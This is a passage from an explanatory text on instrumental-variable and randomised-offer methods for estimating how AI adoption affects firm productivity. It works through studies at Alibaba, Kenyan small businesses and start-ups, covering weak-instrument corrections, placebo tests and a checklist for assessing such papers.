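Kikuchi's other results also conflict with the exclusion restriction. He estimates that AI investment has an effect of 0.031 under chief executives younger than 50 and 0.018 under those aged 60 or more, and suggests that younger leaders are better at using AI. If so, a younger chief executive raises productivity even if the firm's AI spending does not change.

The paper also shows signs of carelessness, and its estimate deserves little weight. The first-stage table controls for industry and the productivity table for firm, yet both report an F-statistic of 26.3. The reference list also credits the study by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues to the wrong people.

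Chief executive departures caused by sudden death or a fixed retirement age would give a better instrument, because the board does not choose their timing. But the successor would still bring a whole approach to management as well as an opinion about AI.

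## Random offers of AI access as instruments

Researchers who can't find a convincing instrument can sometimes create one by offering an AI tool, a course or free advice to a random half of a group of firms or workers. The offer is the instrument for AI use, and independence holds by design because the offer is random. Recipients still choose whether to use AI, so researchers compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not.

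Comparing the outcomes of those randomly offered AI access with the outcomes of those not offered it gives the reduced form, also called the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the first stage gives the effect of use among compliers. The effect of the offer is the relevant one for a company that buys a licence for every employee, because it pays for idle licences too, while an employee deciding whether to open the tool needs the effect of use.

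### The offer and the use at Alibaba

The experiment in *Generative AI in Action* covered 5,940 customer-service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave a random 2,895 of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. About 18% of those with access never used a suggestion.

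The researchers measured use as the daily share of an agent's chats in which the agent sent an AI suggestion, edited or not. Access raised this share by 0.254 (the first stage). It also lowered the logarithm of the time agents took to identify the customer's problem by 0.082, so the effect of use is −0.082 / 0.254 = −0.323. In percentage terms, access cut the time by 7.9%, and using the assistant in every chat would cut it by 27.6%.

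| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Log time to identify the problem | −0.082 (0.012) | −0.323 (0.046) |
| Log length of the chat | −0.011 (0.005) | −0.042 (0.020) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.042 (0.018) | 0.184 (0.079) |
| Share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days | 0.000 (0.002) | 0.000 (0.009) |

Dividing by the first stage also makes the standard errors, in parentheses, about four times as large, so the estimate is bigger but no more certain.

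Monotonicity holds because agents without access could not use the assistant, so access could not have reduced anyone's use. But the estimated effect of use is for a move from using AI in no chats to using it in all of them, and only about 6% of agents with access used it in every chat. The estimate relies on the assumption that the average gain would also apply to chats in which agents ignored the suggestions. The gain may be smaller in those chats, because agents were more likely to use a suggestion when it matched the problem they eventually recorded.

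To test the exclusion restriction, the researchers looked at agents who had access but never used the assistant. Their time to identify a problem hardly changed (0.010, standard error 0.019), so a direct effect of access is unlikely to explain the gain in speed. Their customer ratings rose by 0.039 (standard error 0.030), almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access. The rise could be due to chance, but the test cannot rule out that access improved ratings other than through use.

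Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest prior ratings and lowered them by 0.28 among the highest-rated fifth. The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' work, because those who used it spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly.

Luck may explain part of the difference. The researchers ranked agents on an average of about 37 ratings each, so the bottom group probably included some who had had a bad month and would have improved anyway. In that group, the ratings of agents with access rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect of access is 0.81, so none of that gain is counted as a rebound. The listed controls cover each agent and each day, but do not include a separate trend for each skill group.

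### Random offers to business owners in Kenya

An experiment inside one company cannot show how AI changes the performance of firms in general. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomised across businesses. In 2023 they gave 322 of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to a WhatsApp business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the other 318 business training guides. The adviser replied only to listed phone numbers, so the control group could not use it. About 88% of the owners with access asked it at least one question.

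Otis and colleagues found no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had previously performed below the median did nearly 10% worse when offered the assistant, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. Take-up was 90% in the weaker group and 86% in the stronger one, so dividing the effects of the offer by take-up gives effects of use that are only slightly larger in size, about −0.10 / 0.90 = −0.11 and 0.15 / 0.86 = 0.17.

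These are effects of using this particular assistant. Before the experiment, 38% of the control group used ChatGPT at least once a week. If all of them asked it for business advice, the first stage for AI advice of any kind would be 0.88 − 0.38 = 0.50, and the estimated effects of using AI advice would be about three-quarters larger.

Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker businesses, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes they had made. Access to the assistant raised this share by 12 percentage points, but it did not raise the share among stronger businesses. An average effect close to zero can therefore result from gains and losses that roughly cancel out.

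### Random workshops for start-ups

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, found a much larger effect among 515 start-ups. Every firm received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A random group also attended workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because all firms had the same access, the instrument is information about where to use AI.

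Compared with control firms, firms in the AI workshops found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. According to Buteau's summary of the working paper, there were 255 treated firms and 260 control firms, and the 44% increase amounts to 2.7 extra uses per firm. The researchers used the workshops as an instrument and estimated that each extra use raised revenue by 26%. As a rough check, dividing the logarithm of 1.9 (0.64) by 2.7 gives 0.24, or about 27% more revenue per use.

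The 2.7 extra uses were a 44% increase, so the control group must already have had about six. A yes/no measure of adoption would have shown almost no first stage, even though the treated firms earned nearly twice as much.

The revenue estimate depends heavily on a few companies, because the gains were largest in the top 10% of firms, or about 25 of the treated start-ups. Only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the beginning, and one went from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. Large percentage gains are easier from such a low base, so the result is weak evidence about established firms.

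### How a random offer can still violate the exclusion restriction

Random assignment makes the offer independent of firms' prospects, but the offer can still affect performance without changing AI use. Training, for example, usually teaches more than AI. The start-up workshops included cases of a firm that built several prototypes in parallel and another that put off raising venture capital. A founder could copy either idea without using more AI. The treated firms sought 39.5% less outside capital than the control group, which may partly reflect these cases. If lessons unrelated to AI raised log revenue by 0.20, the effect per use would be (0.64 − 0.20) / 2.7 = 0.16, or about 18% instead of 27%.

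The problem is more serious in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, a trial registered in Chile by Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025). Their online course teaches marketing, record-keeping, inventory management and financial planning through examples that use AI. Better record-keeping can raise profits even without AI, so the trial can estimate the effect of the course, but that effect may not come entirely from AI. Giving the control group the same lessons without the AI examples would solve most of the problem.

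A sales team offered a new tool may also work harder because it expects head office to check the results. The reduced form would include the effect of that effort even if no one opened the tool. Researchers can reduce this bias by giving the control group something equally visible, such as a new tool without AI, and by monitoring both groups in the same way.

Finally, workers without the offer can learn from colleagues who have it. If AI raises the log output of workers who get the offer by 0.10, and their colleagues gain 0.04 by copying some of their methods, comparing the two groups gives an estimated gain of only 0.06. This was probably a small problem at Alibaba, because agents worked independently and 84% of the company's official agents worked entirely from home. In a shared office, researchers would do better to randomise whole teams or firms.

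Competition between firms, whether for sales or for scarce AI graduates, biases the estimate in the opposite direction. For example, if a start-up with the offer wins a sale from one without it, the comparison counts that sale twice.

### Why workers' gains may not appear in firm accounts

At Alibaba, access to the assistant saved about 3 of the 36 seconds agents took to identify a problem. The whole chat, almost eight minutes long on average, became only about 5 seconds shorter. Agents handled between two and three chats at once, so a shorter chat did not free the same amount of working time. To profit from the time saved, the company would have to employ agents for fewer hours, handle more customers or sell more because customers were happier.

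Suppose pay for chat agents makes up 5% of a company's costs and the assistant lets it cut their hours by 1.1%. Its total costs would fall by 0.055%, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in its accounts.

The slowest step in a firm's work can also limit its gains from AI. If a software team writes code twice as fast but the firm still takes a month to test each feature with customers, it may release no more features than before. This is why the start-ups were taught to look for AI uses across the whole business.

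Some experiments measure sales directly. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) randomised AI across millions of users and products at an online retailer. The results ranged from no detectable effect to a 16.3% increase in sales, depending on the task and on how good the retailer's existing practice was. The four applications that raised sales were together worth about $5 per consumer a year.

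Comparing products inside one retailer can overstate the gain from AI. If AI improves the description of one kettle and customers buy it instead of another, the first kettle's sales rise but the retailer's total does not. Comparing customers who see the AI version with customers who don't avoids this problem. But higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profit, and the experiment covers only one company.

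### How many firms an experiment needs

When only some firms take up an offer, the effect of the offer is the first stage multiplied by the effect of use. If AI raises revenue by 10% and the offer raises adoption by 25 percentage points, average revenue rises by 2.5%. Detecting an effect a quarter as large requires a standard error a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the sample must be sixteen times as large.

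With two equal groups, the usual targets of 80% power and 5% significance require

firms per group = 15.7 × (σ / (π × β))²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across firms, π is the first stage and β is the effect of use. In the control group in Kenya, monthly revenue averaged 51,392 shillings after the experiment began and had a standard deviation of 59,353. If those figures applied, detecting a 10% effect of use on revenue would take the following numbers:

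| First stage | Effect of the offer on revenue | Firms per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 10% | 2,100 |
| 50 points | 5% | 8,400 |
| 25 points | 2.5% | 33,500 |
| 10 points | 1% | 209,000 |

The first stage is smaller than take-up when firms in the control group adopt AI on their own. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. If the control group adopted at that rate, 43% of the firms offered access would have to adopt AI to produce a first stage of 25 points.

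Researchers can reduce the required sample by asking firms about their interest before the draw. If this lets them exclude half of the firms, all of which would ignore the offer, the first stage rises from 25 to 50 percentage points and the required sample falls by three-quarters. The result then applies only to interested firms. Controlling for earlier revenue also cuts the required sample by three-quarters if earlier revenue explains three-quarters of the variation between firms.

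Even so, the trials under way are small. Aristidou (2025, *AI Adoption*) registered a UK trial of 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms, all of which attend a workshop on AI. About 50 then get free AI tools for a year, another 50 get the tools and nine months of consulting, and around 200 get nothing more. Because every firm attends the workshop, it cannot explain differences between the groups. Assignment to the tools alone is the cleaner instrument, since consultants may also improve a business in other ways.

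If revenue varied as much among these firms as it did in Kenya, a comparison of 50 firms with 200 could reliably detect an effect of the offer only if it were at least about 51% of average revenue. If earlier revenue explained 90% of the variation, this minimum would fall to about 16%. If the offer also raised AI use by 50 percentage points, the trial could reliably detect an effect of AI use on revenue of about 32% or more. The same comparison could detect a rise in AI adoption of about 22 percentage points or more.

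## Checking an instrument's strength and its exclusion restriction

Even a random offer can be a weak instrument. In the small UK trial of AI tools, the smallest rise in adoption that the researcher could reliably detect is about 22 percentage points, which is only 2.8 times its standard error. Readers can check an instrument's strength from a study's published tables. The exclusion restriction is harder to check because the reduced form combines the effect through AI with any direct effect of the instrument, and no regression can separate them. Researchers instead look for settings where a direct effect would appear on its own, and calculate how much a direct effect of plausible size would change the result.

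### Why an F-statistic of 10 is not enough

With one instrument, the first-stage F-statistic is the squared ratio of the instrument's first-stage coefficient to its standard error. McElheran and colleagues do not report an F-statistic for their survey of manufacturing plants, but their first-stage coefficient is 0.0827 with a standard error of 0.0174, so F = (0.0827 / 0.0174)² = 22.6.

Researchers have traditionally accepted an instrument if its first-stage F-statistic exceeds 10, then calculated a 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) showed that this interval is too narrow. A test that uses 1.96 rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time only if the threshold for F is raised to 104.7. Keeping the threshold at 10 requires replacing 1.96 with 3.43.

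Chance differences in sampling can move both the estimate and its standard error. Suppose the connected districts in a sample contain a few extra ambitious firms, which adopt more AI and also perform better. The reduced form rises, which pulls the estimate up, and the first stage rises too, which makes the standard error smaller. The estimate then looks most precise in the samples where it is furthest from the true effect.

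The correction comes from the worst case, in which the chance errors in adoption and performance are perfectly correlated. Write f for the first stage divided by its standard error, so that F = f², and f₀ for the value f would have without sampling error. The difference z = f − f₀ then follows the standard normal distribution. The t-ratio, which is the gap between the estimate and the true effect divided by the standard error, works out as

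t = z × f / f₀

An ordinary t-test assumes that t equals z. Here a positive z also makes f larger than f₀, which inflates t, while a negative z shrinks it. Almost all the false alarms therefore come from positive values of z, and z exceeds 1.645 in 5% of samples. Setting z = 1.645 and f₀ = f − 1.645 gives the critical value:

1.645 × √F / (√F − 1.645)

In studies with one instrument and one treatment variable, the adjusted 5% critical value for the t-statistic is 3.43 when the first-stage F is 10, 2.60 when it is 20, 2.14 when it is 50 and 1.96 when it is 104.7. The adjustment applies to F-statistics between about 10 and 104.7. Above that, the usual 1.96 is safe.

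In a later version of the paper, Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2021) applied their correction to instrumental-variable studies that the *American Economic Review* published between 2013 and 2019. The median F-statistic was about 46. Among the results that had an F above 10 and were statistically significant under the usual test, about a quarter were no longer significant after the correction.

The correction matters for Babina and colleagues' estimates based on firms' ties to universities with strong AI research. The table shows three of their estimates of how much a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI staff increased log sales. Each row adds controls to the row above.

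| Controls | Estimate (standard error) | F | Corrected critical value | Usual 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, industry and local characteristics | 0.510 (0.125) | 19.3 | 2.63 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.84 |
| Plus growth in 2000–2008 | 0.467 (0.137) | 15.7 | 2.81 | 0.20 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.85 |
| Plus state | 0.317 (0.152) | 18.7 | 2.65 | 0.02 to 0.61 | −0.09 to 0.72 |

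The estimate of 0.510 is 4.08 times its standard error, so it easily passes the corrected test. The estimate of 0.317, from the regression with state controls, is only 2.09 times its standard error, so it passes the usual test but fails the corrected one. However, the instrument is more plausibly independent in that regression, because the controls remove differences between regional economies, while the estimate of 0.510 is more likely to include a regional boom.

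### Anderson-Rubin intervals

Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin devised another solution in 1949, which avoids dividing by the first stage. It works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate value for the effect of AI, such as −0.5.
2. Subtract −0.5 times each firm's AI use from its log productivity. If −0.5 is the true effect, this removes AI's contribution.
3. Regress the remainder on the instrument and the controls. A valid instrument should not predict it, so a statistically significant coefficient rules out −0.5.
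4. Repeat this for every other candidate. The values that survive form the confidence interval.

In terms of the estimates, a candidate β survives if

|reduced form − β × first stage| ≤ 1.96 × the standard error of that difference

McElheran and colleagues estimated a reduced form of −0.0639 (standard error 0.0176) for log value added per worker. The standard errors in their tables imply that the errors in the reduced form and the first stage are almost uncorrelated, so a reader can calculate the Anderson-Rubin interval without the original data. It runs from about −1.5 to −0.3, while the usual interval runs from −1.31 to −0.24. The Anderson-Rubin interval extends further below the estimate of −0.775 than above it, because very large effects can't be ruled out when the first stage is small.

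If F is below 3.84 (1.96 squared), the 95% interval is unbounded because the data are consistent with a first stage of zero. If the first stage is zero, the data contain no information about the size of AI's effect.

An Anderson-Rubin test of zero effect tests whether the reduced-form coefficient is zero, so a reader can judge whether an effect differs from zero by looking at the reduced form alone. Babina and colleagues plot a strong positive relationship between their instrument and sales growth, so an Anderson-Rubin test might reject zero even for the estimate of 0.317. The reduced-form coefficient and its standard error, with state controls, would show whether it does. Lee and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the results in their sample came with an Anderson-Rubin test or interval.

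McElheran and colleagues estimate an effect of −0.587 on total factor productivity, with a standard error of 0.230. With an F of about 23, the corrected critical value is 2.50 and the interval runs from −1.16 to −0.01, a loss of between 1% and 69%. The estimate only just passes the corrected test. All these intervals assume that the instrument is valid.

### Clustering at the level where the instrument varies

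An F-statistic is reliable only if the standard error used to compute it is correct. The usual formula treats firms as independent observations, which is wrong if many of them share the same value of the instrument.

Suppose the instrument is the number of AI policies in a firm's province, and the data cover 100 firms in each of 30 provinces. Firms in the same province also share customers, wages and local officials. If the unexplained parts of two such firms' performance have a correlation of 0.05, the true variance of the estimate is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of

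1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

The standard error is 2.4 times as large as it would be if the firms were independent. If firms' adoption is correlated in the same way, accounting for that correlation lowers an F-statistic of 30 to about 5. The 3,000 firms contain roughly as much information about the policy as 500 independent firms would.

Clustering corrects for this by allowing errors to be correlated among all firms in a group. The group should be the level at which the instrument varies, here the province, with all years included. Grouping by province and year would not be enough, because policies and local booms last for years. With only thirty groups, clustered standard errors can also be too small, so researchers often check them with a bootstrap that resamples whole provinces.

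Standard errors need the same clustering in the first and second stages. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* instead tests its instrument, which is based on counts of provincial policies in China, with the Cragg-Donald statistic, a version of F that assumes independent errors. The paper reports that the statistic exceeds the critical value "at the 15% level". At that level, a test meant to reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time may reject it up to 15% of the time, even if the errors are independent.

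Sometimes there is no obvious single group to cluster by. Babina and colleagues cluster by detailed industry, which allows for shocks that rivals share. But a bank and a retailer that both recruit from Illinois also share any shocks to Illinois graduates, which clustering by industry misses.

### Periods and outcomes that AI could not have affected

Researchers can look for a direct effect by studying a period before firms could use AI. If the instrument predicts growth in that period, something other than AI must explain it. A statistically insignificant result is not enough to pass this test, because the test can miss a large difference when the sample is small. Readers should compare the upper limit of the confidence interval with the reduced form in the AI period.

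Babina and colleagues found that a score one standard deviation higher on their instrument went with 0.006 more employment growth between 2000 and 2008, with a standard error of 0.047, so the true difference could have been as large as 0.10. After 2010, the same difference in score went with 0.464 × 0.330 = 0.153 more employment growth. This check for earlier differences therefore does not rule out that two-thirds of the later gap was already present between 2000 and 2008. The check is more convincing for market value, where the earlier difference was at most about 0.04 and the later one was 0.167.

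They also checked whether firms could have influenced the universities. Companies with plans for AI might have funded AI research at the universities where they recruited, and the instrument would then be a result of those plans. But universities tied to firms that later hired more AI staff did not expand their AI research faster between 2005 and 2010. The estimated difference in the number of AI researchers was 0.5% per standard deviation of later hiring, with a standard error of 0.8%.

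Another check uses a placebo outcome, one that AI should not affect but the suspected direct effect would. The right placebo depends on the objection. If critics suspect that a new gas pipeline helps factories through cheaper fuel, the researcher can test whether the pipeline lowered energy costs per unit of output at firms with no AI in their plants' heating systems or furnaces. If they suspect that firms with university ties hire better graduates, the researcher can look at patents unrelated to computing, which good chemists and engineers would also increase. Total patents would be a poor placebo, because AI may raise them too.

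### Plants whose AI use the instrument did not change

A direct effect of the instrument on performance should also show up in a group where the instrument cannot change adoption. The first stage there is zero, so under the exclusion restriction the reduced form must be zero too. McElheran and colleagues, whose instrument is a manager's report that the plant does not lack AI expertise, applied this test to two kinds of plant. Job shops make small batches to order, so they rarely have enough repeated data to train an AI system. Firms with only one plant often lack the scale to justify the cost.

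| | First stage (standard error) | Reduced form, log value added per worker (standard error) | 95% interval for the reduced form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants | 0.083 (0.017) | −0.064 (0.018) | −0.098 to −0.029 |
| Job shops | −0.020 (0.034) | −0.021 (0.031) | −0.082 to 0.039 |
| Single-plant firms | −0.015 (0.027) | −0.011 (0.028) | −0.067 to 0.045 |

McElheran and colleagues conclude that this is what they would expect if the exclusion restriction held. The estimates are much closer to zero than the one for all plants, but they are imprecise. Both intervals include −0.064, so a direct effect could still account for the entire reduced form. Pooling the two groups as if no plant belonged to both gives −0.016, with an interval from about −0.057 to 0.025. This interval narrowly excludes −0.064 but does not exclude a direct effect of −0.05.

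The choice of groups is sensible in one respect, because a plant's production design is nearly fixed once it opens, so plants did not become job shops in response to the instrument. The result for single-plant firms is also mild evidence against the suspicion that plants without an expertise gap were less productive because they were short of money. A single-plant firm cannot draw on a parent company's funds, so a shortage of money should hurt it more, yet the reduced form for these firms is the smallest in the table. The weak point is the assumption that the direct effect is the same in these plants as in the large, multi-plant firms that supply most of the first stage.

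### A placebo instrument

McElheran and colleagues also tried a different answer to the same survey question as an instrument. About 6% of managers said that AI was already widely used at their plant. This answer strongly predicted AI use (first-stage coefficient 0.603, standard error 0.041), but the estimated effect of AI on log value added per worker was 0.065 (standard error 0.044), not statistically different from zero. They conclude that the large losses in their main estimate do not arise mechanically from the survey question.

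That conclusion is fair but incomplete. The answer is almost a direct measure of adoption, so the estimate has the same selection problem as OLS. It also gives readers enough information to see which plants produce the main result. The table combines the two sets of estimates with the share of managers who gave each answer. The figures are rough because they rest on the assumptions that each manager gave one answer and that the controls work the same way in each group.

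| Manager's answer | Share of plants | AI index, relative to plants without expertise | Log value added per worker, relative to plants without expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of AI expertise | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| AI already widely used | 6% | +0.64 | −0.02 |
| Cost, no use for AI, attitudes or regulation | 82% | +0.05 | −0.07 |

The plants that used by far the most AI were about as productive as the plants that lacked expertise. Nearly all of the productivity gap comes from plants that named other obstacles, and these used hardly any more AI. Taken alone, that comparison implies a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use cuts value added per worker by more than three-quarters. That is hard to believe, so the placebo test supports the main objection to the instrument, that plants held back by cost were already less productive.

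### Why testing only firms without AI misleads

Two 2025 papers test the exclusion restriction on firms that did not adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* uses observations with no AI hiring and no AI assets. Wang and colleagues, who studied AI workers' moves between employers, use companies that never hired AI staff from other firms. Neither paper's instrument predicted these firms' performance, and the researchers treat this as evidence that their instruments are valid.

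As in the earlier check on fibre lines, the firms without AI include compliers only where the instrument is absent, so the test compares different mixes of firms. Suppose that 10 of every 100 firms are always-takers, 10 are compliers and 80 are never-takers, and that compliers are better run, with log productivity 0.18 higher than never-takers even without AI. The example below compares firms without AI in provinces with and without a policy that encourages adoption.

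- With the policy, the compliers have adopted, so the firms without AI are the 80 never-takers. Their average is 0.
- Without the policy, the firms without AI are the 80 never-takers and the 10 compliers. Their average is 10 × 0.18 / 90 = 0.02.

A valid instrument would appear to lower the productivity of firms without AI by 0.02. If the policy also directly raises every firm's productivity by 0.02, the two differences cancel, the test shows no difference, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the exclusion restriction holds. With a first stage of 0.10, the direct effect makes the estimate too high by 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20.

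In general, the bias that this test can hide is

productivity gap between compliers and never-takers / (1 − share of always-takers)

The first stage cancels out of this formula, so the hidden bias does not shrink when the instrument affects only a few firms. The gap between compliers and never-takers is also the kind of selection the instrument was supposed to remove. Following the same firms over time removes constant gaps, but compliers may also grow faster than never-takers.

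Another problem with Wang and colleagues' test is that companies that have never hired AI workers from other firms have no natural value of either instrument. The test therefore has almost nothing to compare, and an insignificant result was close to inevitable.

A sounder test defines the group by something the instrument could not have changed. Researchers can choose industries where AI had no practical use, as McElheran and colleagues did with job shops. They can also use data from before the policy to predict which firms were very unlikely to adopt AI, and include all of them in the test, even any that later adopted it.

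### How large a direct effect would have to be

None of these tests can show that a direct effect is exactly zero. The economists Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi proposed a method that replaces this assumption with a range. It starts from the equation

performance = β × AI use + γ × instrument + other causes

where γ is the instrument's direct effect. Standard instrumental-variable estimation assumes that γ = 0. Their method takes these steps:

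1. Choose the smallest and largest plausible values of γ.
2. For each value in that range, subtract γ × instrument from performance and run two-stage least squares on the result.
3. Report the interval that contains all the resulting confidence intervals.

A researcher who thinks small direct effects are more likely than large ones can weight the values of γ accordingly, which produces a narrower interval.

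With one instrument, step 2 simply subtracts the bias from the direct effect, which is γ divided by the first stage. For McElheran and colleagues' estimate for total factor productivity, the corrected effect is −0.587 − γ / 0.0827:

| Direct effect of reporting no expertise gap (γ) | Corrected effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | −0.83 | −56% |
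| 0 | −0.59 | −44% |
| −0.01 | −0.47 | −37% |
| −0.02 | −0.35 | −29% |
| −0.03 | −0.22 | −20% |
| −0.04 | −0.10 | −10% |
| −0.05 | +0.02 | +2% |

If the instrument lowered productivity by about 5% for reasons unrelated to AI (−0.587 × 0.0827 = −0.049), that direct effect would account for the whole loss.

A much smaller direct effect would make the estimate statistically insignificant. With the usual critical value of 1.96, the confidence interval reaches zero once γ is about −0.011, a productivity difference of 1.1%. With the corrected critical value of 2.50, a difference of only about 0.1% is enough.

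The range for γ should come from evidence, and here the zero-first-stage groups provide some. Their pooled interval for a direct effect on value added per worker is −0.057 to 0.025. If that interval also holds for total factor productivity, the corrected estimate lies anywhere between −0.89 and +0.10, before allowing for sampling error in the main estimate. The instrument therefore does not establish even the sign of AI's effect at these plants. McElheran and colleagues' comparison of the same firms over time is better evidence that the sign was negative.

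The university instrument is less sensitive to direct effects because its first stage is 0.464. A direct effect of 0.05 would shift the sales estimate of Babina and colleagues by 0.11, but it would shift the estimate for manufacturing plants by 0.60. Differences in sales growth before 2010 suggest a direct effect between −0.110 and 0.046 over eight years. If those differences had continued after 2010, correcting for them would move the estimate of 0.317 to between 0.22 and 0.55, again before sampling error. This range does not account for any advantage that emerged only after 2010.

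For fibre lines, researchers can base the range of possible direct effects on firm performance on studies of the same network's effects before AI spread. A random offer needs the narrowest range, since the researcher can often list everything the offer contained.

### When two instruments agree

Researchers often present a second instrument that gives a similar estimate. When either instrument could be invalid, this agreement is reassuring to the extent that the two would fail for different reasons, because instruments that share a flaw can produce the same wrong estimate.

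In the invented fibre-line example, a direct effect of 0.01 from faster file transfers and calls doubled the estimated effect of AI from 0.10 to 0.20. Suppose that a nearby data centre raises adoption by 5 percentage points and has a direct effect of 0.005 for the same reason. Using it as the instrument also gives an estimate of 0.10 + 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.20. An overidentification test, the standard test for comparing several instruments, checks only whether their estimates differ, so it would not detect that both are too high.

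A flaw shared by two instruments can be hard to spot. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) uses two instruments to estimate how remote work affects US firms' hiring for generative AI skills, not their performance. One is based on how many jobs in a firm's local labour markets can be done from home, which puts pressure on the firm to offer remote work too. The other is based on commuting times in the same places. Both give similar results. The estimate from the main instrument implies that 10 percentage points more remote hiring in 2021–2022 raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by about 0.4 points.

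But Schubert multiplies both measures by the share of the firm's jobs that people can do from home, and calculates both measures from the cities where the firm hired in 2019. Big cities tend to have long commutes and many office jobs. If firms with mostly office jobs adopted AI faster in big cities for another reason, such as having more AI consultants nearby, both instruments would overstate the effect of remote work. Schubert controls separately for the firm's job mix and its labour markets, which removes the effect of each but not an effect that depends on the two together.

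Agreement between instruments also means little if the estimates are imprecise. Wang and colleagues' two instruments give coefficients of 0.008 (standard error 0.004) and 0.007 (standard error 0.002). If the two errors are unrelated, the true values could differ by as much as 0.01, which is more than either estimate. Both instruments also separate companies that recruit AI staff from those that do not, so they probably share a bias.

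Two valid instruments can give different estimates if they lead different firms to adopt AI and those firms gain different amounts, so disagreement doesn't prove that an instrument is invalid. For example, we shouldn't expect the same estimate from a voucher that attracts small shops and a training course that attracts engineering firms. The most useful second instrument is one whose likely bias runs in the opposite direction from the first. If a plausible direct effect would push one estimate up and another would push the second down, the true effect probably lies between them.

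### A checklist for judging a paper

1. **Find the reduced form and its standard error.** If the instrument has no clear effect on performance, the paper has no clear evidence that AI does.
2. **Find the first-stage F-statistic, or calculate it from the first stage.** If it is below 104.7, use the corrected critical value or an Anderson-Rubin interval.
3. **Check the clustering.** It should match the level at which the instrument varies, in both stages.
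4. **Write down every other way the instrument could affect performance.** Then see which of these the paper's tests could have detected.
5. **Compare the confidence intervals of the placebo tests with the main reduced form.** A test that could not have detected a direct effect of that size is weak evidence.
6. **Check how the researchers chose the groups for those tests.** The instrument should not influence who belongs to them.
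7. **Multiply the estimate by the first stage.** The result is the direct effect that would explain the whole finding. If an effect of that size is easy to believe, the estimate should carry little weight.
8. **If there are several instruments, ask what they have in common.** Look for a shared source of bias before counting their agreement as support.

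## Why the estimates differ and which firms they describe

Estimates of AI's effect on firms range from a 32% rise in sales to a 44% fall in total factor productivity. Flawed instruments explain some of that spread, but much of it would remain even if every instrument were valid, because the studies measure different outcomes, count AI use in different units and describe different firms. The table lists the main estimates that use an instrument or a random offer.

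| Study | Estimated effect | Unit of AI use | Period and kind of AI | Instrument | Firms the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Sales +32% over eight years | One standard deviation more growth in the share of AI staff | 2010–2018, predictive | Ties to universities with strong AI research | Listed companies outside technology that found AI staff through those ties |
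| Hampole and colleagues | Revenue +9.7 points, total factor productivity +7.5 points over five years | One standard deviation more AI applications | 2014–2023, mainly predictive | Ties to universities whose graduates build AI | Listed companies that built AI because of those ties |
| McElheran and colleagues | Total factor productivity −44% | One standard deviation on an index of AI use | 2021, predictive | Manager does not name a lack of AI expertise | About 3% of manufacturing plants |
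| Aldasoro and colleagues | Turnover per employee +4% | Resembling US firms that use AI | 2019–2024, predictive and generative | AI use at similar US firms | Unknown, because there is no first stage |
| Bilgin and Ottaviano | Labour productivity and export intensity rise | Adopting AI | 2021–2024, predictive and generative | Fibre along gas pipelines | Newly connected firms, mostly small and medium-sized |
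| Otis and colleagues | No detectable average change in revenue or profit | Access to an AI business adviser | 2023, GPT-4 | Random offer | Small Kenyan businesses whose owners used the adviser |
| *Mapping AI into Production* | Revenue +26% | One more use for AI | Language models, ten-week programme | Random workshops | Start-ups that found more uses because of the workshops |

### Putting +32%, +4% and −44% on one scale

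The three studies' estimates for labour productivity are about zero, +4% and −54%. The 32% estimate is for total sales, and the implied effect on sales per worker is roughly zero. The 4% is already per employee. The −54% is the estimate for value added per worker in manufacturing plants (−0.775 in logs).

The units still differ, because the 4% is a reduced-form estimate and the other two are effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use. In reduced form, the instruments are associated with differences of +0.147 in log sales, +0.041 in log turnover per employee and −0.064 in log value added per worker. Most of the gap between +32% and −44% comes from dividing by the first stage. The manufacturing study divides by 0.083, which turns a 6% gap between plants into a loss of about half.

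The studies also cover different time horizons. Babina and colleagues measured growth over eight years and found that it picked up two to three years after companies invested in AI. McElheran and colleagues measured productivity once, in 2021, without knowing when each plant had started using AI, so some plants may have been in the first months of a costly change.

### How to profile compliers

Researchers cannot say which firms are compliers, but they can describe them as a group. The method compares first stages:

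share of compliers with a trait / share of all firms with it = first stage among firms with the trait / overall first stage

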